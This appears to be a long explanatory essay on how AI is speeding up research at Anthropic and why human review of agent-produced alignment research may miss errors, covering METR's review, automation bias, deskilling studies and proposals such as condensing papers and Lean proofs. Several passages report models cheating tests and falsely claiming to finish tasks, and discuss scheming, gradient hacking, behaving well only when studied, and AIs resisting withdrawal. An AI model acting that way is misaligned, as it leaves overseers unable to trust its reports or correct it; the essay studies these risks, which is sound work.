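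If a company's researchers each get 2.5 times as much done, its research speeds up by less than that, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa borrows a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research grows with labour to the power 0.55 and computing power to the power 0.45. With computing power held fixed, the company's research would go about 1.7 times as fast. Doubling its speed through labour alone would require each researcher to produce 3.5 times as much.

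So an eightfold rise in code could mean research goes less than twice as fast. Several steps in this estimate are weak, including the guess that coding took half of researchers' time. Kwa also discloses that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic's claims about its overall speed have grown during 2026. In April, in a statement Kwa quotes, the company said the speedup from AI was "well short of" a sustained doubling. It credited Mythos Preview's jump in capability to human research. In a passage that *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reproduces, Anthropic says it interviewed the people involved to confirm that AI had not helped significantly. Faster progress therefore does not prove that AI is causing it. Epoch AI likewise found acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and linked it to reasoning models, which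 work through a problem step by step before answering.

By August, Anthropic was close to a threshold it had set for itself. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By the time it reaches that point, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less sure in the private version, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

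In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In an earlier review, METR had criticised Anthropic for overlooking the chance that AI would greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

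METR published a much larger study on the same day, 5 November 2026, after 11 weeks with the company's internal data and about 15 interviews with staff. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes its main conclusions at length:

- Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.
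- Scores on an index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- Faster growth in training compute was not the cause.
- AI probably accounted for most of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the increase in speed. If progress is twice as fast, AI alone makes it about 1.8 times as fast. This is close to the 1.7 that follows from Kwa's estimate, which started from lines of code. The two estimates cover different periods and share some assumptions about how research works, so the agreement is only mildly reassuring.

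Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of the conclusions and promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

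The remaining evidence has known weaknesses. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, report METR's warning that the gain may be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Alignment research contains many questions that neither can grade, so its speed-up could be well below twofold. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the pace before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look better than it is.

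If AI has doubled the overall speed of research, requiring humans to understand the work slows it only slightly when understanding takes a tenth of the original time. Assuming nobody has made understanding faster, AI must have made everything else 2.25 times as fast, so a developer that handed all the understanding to AI as well would only raise the overall speed-up from 2 to 2.25. If understanding takes three tenths of the original time, the same step would raise the speed-up from 2 to 3.5, which is much more tempting. The temptation also grows as AI gets faster, and METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop further progress within a year, although it was not confident about this.

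### More to read for each step forward

In informal polls cited in METR's study, Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a faster individual does not make the whole company equally fast.

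Still, the reading load can grow faster than progress does. If people and their agents produce eight times as much code while the company advances only twice as fast, each step forward comes with four times as much code to sort through. The true ratio could be lower, because the two figures come from different months and some of the extra code is padding or of little use. But someone has to find out which code is padding.

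At Anthropic, human code review has already become a bottleneck, and employees come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

Anthropic has responded partly by having an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change before it enters the codebase. When the company tested the reviewer on old changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Human engineers had let these bugs through, so the reviewer can catch some bugs that they miss.

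## Why human review misses errors

Anthropic could trace the bugs its engineers let through because those bugs caused incidents. A mistake in the evidence that a model is safe may have no visible effect until the model is in use, so reviewers have to find it before then. They may miss it even if they have time to read everything, partly because of how AI agents learn to do research and partly because of how people behave around machines that are usually right.

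### Errors without sabotage

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, make the most detailed case for expecting this. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, so they have no agents to sell. They consider a plan that draws on proposals by Carlsmith, Leike and others:

1. Researchers build an agent that can do experimental alignment work, and confirm that it is not scheming. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.
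2. The agent and its human colleagues study how to align the next, more capable agent.
3. They combine the evidence into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is safe to use. Here that mostly means the probability that it is not scheming.
4. If the risk looks low enough, the developer puts the new agent to work, and it helps to assess its own successor.

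The agents do more of the research in each round. The hope is that each agent is only a little more capable than the last, so that the earlier agent can still do the research needed to align the later one.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that this plan could give the developer a convincing assessment that is badly wrong, even if the agents doing the research are not scheming. The plan could therefore fail even if the developer had a perfect test for scheming in today's agents. They set aside two other ways it could fail. An agent that is already scheming could sabotage the research, or nobody might find a way to align the next agent, though the developer would then know that the plan had failed.

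The assumption still allows isolated misconduct by the agents, such as exploiting a flawed measure of success. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' published figures on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. People can easily catch a false claim to have finished a task they know is impossible, but they have no such shortcut for checking an agent's report that a model is honest.

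### Tasks that people judge badly

Bowkis and colleagues, following Leike, distinguish crisp research tasks from fuzzy ones. People can verify success on a crisp task, such as writing a mathematical proof or the code for an experiment, and experts agree on the answer. For a fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, it is hard to specify what makes an answer good, and reasonable experts may disagree.

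Bowkis and colleagues worry about "hard-to-supervise" fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Other fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Most people can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, even if they can't define one precisely. If reviewers made random mistakes, a developer could hire more of them and many of the mistakes would cancel out. If they all make the same mistakes, hiring more reviewers only makes the developer more confident in the wrong answer. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted, without good evidence, that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

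Alignment research depends on several tasks of this kind. Researchers can't put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm just to see whether it does any, so they instead test its honesty, look for warning signs inside the network, and try their methods on weaker models. Someone then has to judge how much those results reveal about the powerful model, combine all the evidence into one estimate, and steer the research so that it is broad enough.

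People still largely define the measure, combine the evidence and choose the problem themselves. Keeping people in charge of these steps does not ensure they are done correctly, because human assessments contain systematic errors too.

Work that looks clear-cut also involves judgment calls. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build a realistic situation, how to interpret an ambiguous response and what to put in its report. A reviewer who checks only that the code runs has not checked these decisions.

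### Why an agent's mistakes could be harder to find

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why human review would catch fewer errors in an agent's research than in a person's, even if both make the same sort of mistake.

The most convincing reason that human review misses errors is that developers train agents on human approval. Training discourages the mistakes that human judges spot, but not the ones they miss, and it may even reward those. Suppose an agent makes 100 kinds of mistake and its judges can recognise 80 of them. Perfect training on their verdicts would remove those 80. The agent's work would be much better, but a reviewer with the same abilities as the judges would catch none of the 20 kinds that remain. Human researchers also try to please reviewers, but the pressure on them is weaker.

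Agents can also make mistakes that no person would make. In one example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent writes a test for scheming and saves it in a file called "scheming_test.py", so the tested model can tell that it is being tested for scheming. Reviewers who are used to human mistakes might not check the file name. Wen and colleagues' agents similarly cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. The researchers did discover the cheating, though, and a strange mistake can be easier to notice because it is strange. Reviewers are more likely to miss such mistakes when they read only the agent's report and never look at the work.

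Another reason is that agents resemble each other. Copies of one model share weights, data and training, so they are likely to share blind spots. A hundred of their papers are more like the work of one author than of a whole field. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, nearly all the agents' methods against sycophancy used the same basic approach. Switching to another company's model may not help much, since GPT-5.6 Sol repeated nearly all of Claude's mistakes when Kirgis and colleagues tried it. The similarity does help a reviewer who finds a shared fault, because they know to look for it in the other agents' work.

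As the volume of research grows, it becomes harder to see when papers depend on the same weak assumption. Ten papers form 45 pairs, while a thousand form almost 500,000, and any pair might share such an assumption. Reviewers under pressure to get through more work are also more likely to miss ordinary mistakes.

Finally, the methods that align a superintelligence may rest on arguments that people can't follow at all. These arguments might use unfamiliar concepts, or rules of thumb that an AI has picked up from more data than anyone could read. This is the most speculative of the five reasons. The human graders in Kirgis and colleagues' study easily saw what was wrong with the agents' papers, so this reason does not apply to research agents in 2026.

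The problem would grow if agents began to design the measures as well. People invented the "performance gap recovered" score that Wen and colleagues' agents tried to raise. If an agent invents the next score and that score has a hidden flaw, every method that other agents develop to raise it will inherit the flaw.

These arguments are not backed by any measurement of how many errors get through. Bowkis and colleagues say only that, after human review, AI research could contain more errors than comparable human research. They suggest studying this by having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team try to find them with AI help. This would show which errors people miss, though planted errors may differ from those that training produces.

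### Ten sound papers and a wrong conclusion

An overall safety assessment can also be wrong even when every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that has written ten papers, each with some evidence that the agent's successor is not scheming. Together, the papers make scheming look very unlikely. But all ten may rely on the persona selection model, a theory that explains an AI system's behavior by the character it has learned to play. If the theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten papers could be invalid.

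They give no figures, but invented ones show how large the effect can be. Suppose a reviewer starts out thinking that the new agent is as likely to be scheming as not. Each paper reports a result that is three times as likely if the agent is not scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, the reviewer can multiply:

odds of scheming = 1 : 3¹⁰ = 1 : 59,049

This is a probability of about 0.002%. Now suppose there is a fixed 10% chance that the shared assumption is false. In that case the papers are worthless, and the probability of scheming stays at 50%:

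probability of scheming = 0.9 × 0.00002 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.05

The risk is about 5%, roughly 3,000 times as high as it seemed. Writing more papers does almost nothing to lower it:

| Papers | Risk if all are independent | Risk with a 10% chance of a false shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 27.5% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 8.2% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 5.4% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 5.0% |
| 20 | 0.00000003% | 5.0% |

After five papers, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the assumption. Another fifteen papers of the same kind would lower the risk by less than half a percentage point, while research that cut the doubt about the assumption from 10% to 5% would lower it to about 2.9%. A developer with thousands of agents can easily produce the fifteen papers, and the added evidence will look impressive.

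The calculation treats the 10% as fixed, but ten favourable results should also change the reviewer's confidence in the assumption. Suppose that if the assumption is true, a test gives a favourable result 90% of the time for a safe agent and 30% of the time for a scheming one. If the assumption is false, the tests might always give favourable results for either kind of agent, perhaps because the agent recognises them. Ten favourable results out of ten would then make the assumption more likely to be false, and Bayes' rule puts the risk of scheming at about 19%. If the tests would instead give favourable results only 60% of the time under a false assumption, ten in a row would be evidence that the assumption is true, and the risk would fall to about 0.2%. The reviewer therefore needs to know how the tests would behave if the assumption were false to choose between these estimates.

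Some shared weaknesses are easy to find, such as two papers using the same technique for reading a network's internals. Checking papers two at a time may not reveal others, because three things can be related even when no two of them are. For example, if you toss two coins, knowing how one landed doesn't help you predict how the other landed or whether they match, but any two of those three facts determine the third. Bowkis and colleagues warn that groups of papers can depend on each other in a similar way.

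The connections between papers can also change suddenly. Many papers might rely on the assumption that a model can't interfere with its own training (gradient hacking). If the next agent learns to do this, all those papers become unreliable at once.

Reviewers could ask an agent to pick out the few papers that matter most, but they would then be trusting its judgement. Bowkis and colleagues also propose having agents condense a body of research into a few new papers. Engineers who write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, can use a Bayesian belief network to map how pieces of evidence depend on each other. This should help with the dependencies that somebody has thought of.

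Because people can't reliably correct such errors, Bowkis and colleagues want agents that do these tasks well from the start. One approach is to train them on related tasks with known answers. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it becomes good at designing new ones. But people can tell whether this worked only if they can judge the new tests. Developers could also try scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge work they could not judge alone, often by splitting a big question into smaller ones. Uncertain findings that share an unknown weakness are hard to combine, but existing methods assume that the smaller answers fit together easily, like the steps of a proof.

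### Trusting a machine that is usually right

The reviewers discussed so far were attentive, and failed because the errors were hard to see. Research on automation suggests that reviewers will not always be attentive. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on two related problems. Complacency means checking a machine too little, and it appears when other tasks compete with the machine for people's attention. Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or overlooking a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

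Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals.

People may still do better with the machines than without them. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed the evidence with a focus on healthcare, where software advises clinicians on their decisions. In most of the research, performance improved overall, but researchers often failed to recognise the new errors that the software could introduce. Research agents could also improve overall performance while introducing new errors.

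A system doesn't have to be very accurate for people to trust it. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* cites research in which people became less likely to question a system once they thought it was right at least 70% of the time. A research agent would probably have to be more accurate than that before anyone relied on it for safety work.

Adding a second reviewer may help less than a developer expects. If two reviewers each independently miss 30% of the errors, only 9% get past both, but if they miss the same errors, 30% do. *Check the box!* describes a flight-simulator study in which crews were as prone to automation bias as people deciding alone.

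The same article reports that making people responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias. Participants who learned about the bias and were told to verify the system also did better than those who had not. The second result doesn't fully agree with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion about instructions, unless instructions reduce the bias without removing it. A developer could reasonably make a named person answerable for each technique that safety depends on, but shouldn't expect that to solve the problem.

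Much of this research is about pilots and clinicians, who often have to decide quickly. Complacency should be less severe in alignment researchers, who can spend days on a paper, know that agents sometimes cheat, and have the job of looking for faults. But neither extra time nor a system that explains itself in words fully protects against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* mentions a randomized study in which physicians showed automation bias when working out diagnoses with a language model, even when the model was wrong.

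People in AI laboratories also have competing work, and human code review has already become a bottleneck there. Alignment researchers probably have the same tendency to miss errors, but these studies don't establish how strong it is, because none measured how often they miss a fault in an agent's work.

### Losing the ability to check

Complacent reviewers could still find an error if something made them look harder, unless they had lost the necessary skill or never learned it.

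The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, where AI software points out possible growths in the bowel while the doctor examines it. Budzyń and colleagues published a study of this in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, they looked at 19 experienced endoscopists in four Polish centres and compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after, also done without AI.

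Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

The study doesn't show that the software caused the drop. Nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, so differences in the patients or the season could explain it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, gave a similar warning in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). Budzyń and colleagues, quoted by HMP Global Learning Network, wrote only that continuous exposure to AI "might" reduce detection.

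A newer trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
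| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped only the less experienced doctors. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement to last, but after they took the software away, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level, after adjustment for differences between patients.

The Norwegian trial is larger and its comparison was planned in advance, so it weakens the case for a general loss of skill. It doesn't refute the Polish study, because the two measured different outcomes and the Norwegian trial also lacked a control group. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. For experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise.

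Neither study provides much direct evidence about alignment researchers. Spotting a growth on a screen is a visual task, while finding a flaw in a training method takes knowledge and reasoning. The endoscopists also still did the whole procedure themselves, and the software only pointed out possible growths. A researcher whose agents design, run and write up the experiments gets much less practice than the endoscopists did.

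*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) is a closer comparison. Shen and Tamkin did the study at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools and had no commercial reason to want the result they found. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio and were told to work as fast as possible. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

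The group with AI scored about 50%, and the group without it scored about 65%. The difference was 4.15 points out of 27, or 0.74 standard deviations, and it appeared at every level of experience. It was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill reviewers need most. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more about finding errors because it ran into more of them and had to fix them.

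The AI group was about two minutes faster on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Everyone in the AI group finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people in the other group ran out of time.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the participants into six patterns:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average score |
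|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who asked the AI only about concepts scored as well as the group without AI and still finished quickly. But the groups were tiny, and because participants chose their own approach, those who asked about concepts may have been better learners anyway. Anthropic itself says that the comparison does not show a causal link, and that the quiz came too soon after the tasks to measure lasting skill.

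This trial is closer to alignment research because the participants had to understand something new while an AI could do the work for them. It supports the earlier suspicion that people take longer to understand a method when an agent has built it. But the participants spent only an hour with an unfamiliar library, while alignment researchers spend years on their research. The participants also had no time to study the AI's work afterwards, as researchers can. Shen and Tamkin expect people to lose more understanding with agents that work on their own, because writing questions for the AI made some participants think, but they didn't test this.

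Other studies also suggest that the effect depends on how people use AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with the option to ask it for help, then without it again. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone. They may have been weaker solvers to begin with, although people also asked more often when help cost them less.

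*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower skill growth among most users, but not among those on the rosters of two elite competitions. One explanation is that competitions that ban AI select people who use it to practise better rather than to avoid practising. Alignment teams are also highly selective, so their members may resemble the elite group.

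Such selection works only if somebody still tests people without AI, and it is hard to keep participants from using it. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot they gave stricter warnings, and about 25% still did. They then switched to a different recruitment platform and used screen recordings to check for AI use.

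Experienced researchers are probably at less risk than their successors. Today's experts learned to recognise bad experiments partly by running them, and agents now run most experiments. If newcomers don't get that practice, they will take longer to understand each new technique, while the number of techniques keeps growing. No study has followed researchers long enough to show whether this is happening.

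### Whether alignment can learn from its failures

Some alignment researchers expect their field to correct its own errors, just as physicists eventually abandoned the aether without reviewing every paper perfectly. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Leike, who now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, argues that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as their models improve.

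Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who has worked at the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, thinks alignment is much easier than people expected because developers can fail many times, survive and learn from it. In his view, they can do so because no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Building a model takes a lot of capital, models improve relatively slowly during training, and progress so far has been very smooth. On this view, developers can usually recover from missing an error in a safety assessment.

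Researchers can also deliberately create models that misbehave under controlled conditions, called "model organisms", and see which remedies work. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, values them as a way to repeatedly test and refine remedies.

Bowkis and colleagues agree that iteration corrects mistakes where hypotheses are easy to test, as in physics. It works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are hard to verify. In alignment, the decisive test is to use the model where it could do real harm. If the safety assessment was too optimistic, the developer will release a misaligned AI before anyone discovers the mistake. The developer can withdraw a weak AI and try again, but if the AI is powerful enough to resist withdrawal, the failure may be irreversible.

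Model organisms only partly answer this objection. They let researchers practise on models weaker than people, but the faults of these models are often easy to see. Such models tend to write down their intentions or deceive people clumsily. A remedy that works on them may not work on a model that does neither.

The optimists accept much of this. Leike told Transformer that alignment research is still on "easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman yet. Hubinger thinks the crucial problem is supervising systems smarter than people, and says nobody has yet seen how current methods will perform on it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks basic scalable oversight has worked better than he expected, but that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" with very superhuman models.

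How many failures people can survive is still disputed. Suppose a developer builds ten generations of AI, and each safety assessment has an independent 5% chance of being badly wrong. The chance of at least one bad failure is then about 40%. If people can recover from a failure in any of the first eight generations, only a failure in the last two would be disastrous, and the chance of that is about 10%. That chance would be lower if the early failures taught the developer enough to make later assessments more reliable, and higher if the early models failed in ways that had little to do with how the later ones fail.

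Learning from failures also takes time. People have to notice that something went wrong, find the cause and test a remedy before the next generation of AI has the same fault. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about alignment, fears there won't be enough time for this before AI reaches human level. Garriga-Alonso's optimism depends on progress staying smooth, and an intelligence explosion would allow far fewer rounds of trial and error.

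## Making AI research easy for people to follow

Researchers could fit more rounds of trial and error into the same time if each round took less effort to understand. AI might make that possible, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A computer may need years to find the two large primes that multiply to a given number, but anyone can then confirm them with one multiplication. An AI that makes discoveries can also explain them. It can answer questions all day, rewrite a proof for readers with a different background, and run in a thousand copies that only write explanations. In the simple speed-up model, making people understand five times as fast roughly tripled the overall speed without anyone having to give up understanding any of the research.

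The weak point of this argument is that people can check the prime numbers by multiplying them, but have no comparable way to check whether a model is honest. An explanation can also persuade people without being correct, especially if developers trained the AI on human approval.

### Research that experiments can settle

In April 2025 Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorted research by how people can evaluate it:

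- In "number go up" research, people check whether a score improved, such as how often a model lies on a test.
- In normal science there may be no single score, but experiments or mathematics limit what people can reasonably believe. Carlsmith includes physics, biology and mathematics itself.
- In conceptual research, people can only think about a claim and argue over it. Philosophy and long-range forecasting belong here, and so do safety cases, threat models and overall strategies for alignment.

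The sorting depends on how people can check the work, not on the kind of thinking behind it. Einstein's relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because people could test it against observations.

People have a good record of judging normal science, where experts have reached wide agreement and made clear progress, but a much weaker one on conceptual questions. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about alignment because so much of it is experimental. For example, researchers have shown that training a model to write insecure code makes it misaligned more generally, and anyone with a similar model can repeat the experiment. Alignment researchers also have better access to what they study than biologists or neuroscientists do, because they can inspect and alter a network's internals and rerun experiments as fast as their computers allow.

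His plan is to use the research people can judge to make the rest safe to automate:

1. AI systems take over experimental alignment research, at the level of the best human experts.
2. They run huge numbers of experiments on methods of evaluating research. One experiment would see whether physicists who don't know string theory can use an AI to reproduce recent string theory results that the AI has never seen. Another would plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI help lets people find them.
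3. They also study how AI behaviour carries over from easy tasks to hard ones, and improve the tools for reading a network's internals. This matters where people can't judge the work itself and have to judge the system that produced it.
4. Developers use whatever passes these tests to decide which AI systems they can trust with conceptual research.

This is less circular than it sounds. A developer can build an AI that does physics without doing much physics. Similarly, Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that developers can build an AI that makes major conceptual advances without first having to make such advances themselves.

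The move from the third step to the fourth is the weakest. Physicists can compare a string theory answer with the known result, but there is no known result to check a new safety case against. Bowkis and colleagues raise the same problem about training agents on related tasks. Carlsmith concedes that these experiments are harder to run in the fields most like conceptual alignment research. He suggests partial substitutes, such as asking AI systems to forecast what will happen in a simulated society and then running the simulation to check the forecast.

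Experimental research also involves conceptual judgements, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents got these wrong. Human graders noticed the errors, as Carlsmith would expect, but even the first step of his plan requires some of the judgement he hopes to automate later. He also notes that human researchers disagree about which existing alignment research is good, which makes "as good as the best experts" hard to define.

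Scheming would do more damage, since an AI that behaves well because it knows it is being studied ruins the behavioural evidence in the third step.

Everything then depends on how good the methods of evaluation can get. Four of them already exist, at least as detailed proposals.

### Condensing a thousand papers into five

Bowkis and colleagues' idea of having agents condense a body of research, which they call "compactification", goes further than writing summaries. It starts from everything the agents have found so far:

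1. Every so often, an agent produces a small number of completely new studies, designed to carry as much of the accumulated knowledge as possible.
2. A second agent reads only the new studies and predicts the conclusions of the original papers.
3. The better its predictions, the higher the score of the condensed version.
4. Developers train agents to raise this score, and human reviewers read the result.

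One way to measure this is to subtract what the second agent could have guessed anyway. Suppose it gets 60% of the conclusions right from general knowledge and 90% after reading five condensed studies. The studies then supplied (90 − 60) / (100 − 60), or three quarters, of what it was missing.

A person could read five studies carefully, but not a thousand. An overall safety assessment would also rest on fewer pieces of evidence, so reviewers would have fewer hidden connections between them to look for. But Bowkis and colleagues propose this as future research and do not report testing it.

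The scoring rule rewards agreement with the original papers, whether or not they are true. If all thousand papers share a false assumption, the best condensed version will share it too. The rule also favours common findings. Suppose 990 papers found no sign of scheming and ten did. Five studies that found no sign of scheming would let the second agent predict 99% of the conclusions, but would leave out the ten papers people most need to see. Developers could give those papers more weight, but somebody would have to recognise their importance first.

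The second agent is also an AI, so training could produce studies that are clear to another AI but baffling to people. Developers could guard against this by sometimes asking human researchers to make the predictions. That would take up experts' time, but it would measure whether people had understood the research, which the original score does not.

### Teaching people what a machine has found

Chess provides some evidence that people can learn from an AI that is far better than they are. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself.

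They treated a concept as a piece of knowledge that one player can pass to another and that helps with a task. Inside AlphaZero's network, they represented it as a vector v, a list of numbers with one entry for each internal feature. For each concept they solved this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v fitting the examples of the concept

‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Keeping it small sets most of the entries to zero, which removes information the concept doesn't need. The team then discarded concepts that contained nothing that wasn't already in human games, and concepts that a second AI couldn't learn from examples. They turned the rest into puzzles whose solution was AlphaZero's move.

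Four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, first tried to solve puzzles on three or four concepts. Next they saw AlphaZero's analysis of the same puzzles. Then they got new puzzles on the same concepts. The paper gives percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
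| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

All four grandmasters improved, but one improved by only a single puzzle. The new puzzles may have been easier, and the study had no control group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's analysis. On the other hand, the grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but played something else, which counted as a mistake.

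The grandmasters' comments are better evidence of understanding than their scores. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square from which it would soon have to retreat, to provoke the opponent into advancing a pawn. The advance created a small weakness that made a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. The grandmaster had chosen the more natural bishop move. After seeing the analysis, he could explain in his own words what the provocation achieved. He also found AlphaZero's plan in two of four new puzzles about the same concept, having found none before.

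Teaching could also fail. One grandmaster, tested on a concept about playing for space with less material, found the right move before the lesson but chose a wrong one on a new puzzle afterwards.

Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero has knowledge that people don't yet have but could grasp. Their experiment supports this for the concepts they taught, all of which had already been tested to confirm that another AI could learn them. It doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge would fail that test, or how much the method missed because the network stores it in a more complicated form.

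Teaching alignment concepts this way would be harder. The chess players were among the best in the world, and each had to work through dozens of difficult positions to learn three or four concepts. Chess puzzles also come with solutions from a program that everyone knows is stronger than the players. A research agent could produce examples of a warning sign of deception inside a network, for instance, but they would be of little use unless somebody already knew which of the example models were deceptive.

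### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics allows far stronger checks. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the correctness of research-level proofs is hard to establish without expert review. A programming language called Lean can take over much of that work:

1. Someone writes the theorem, and the definitions it uses, in Lean.
2. An AI writes a proof in the same language.
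3. A program goes through the proof and rejects it if any step doesn't follow.
4. A person confirms that the theorem, as written, means what its author claims.

The last step usually takes much less time than reading the proof, so a mathematician who can't follow the argument can still know the theorem is true.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They came from posing roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

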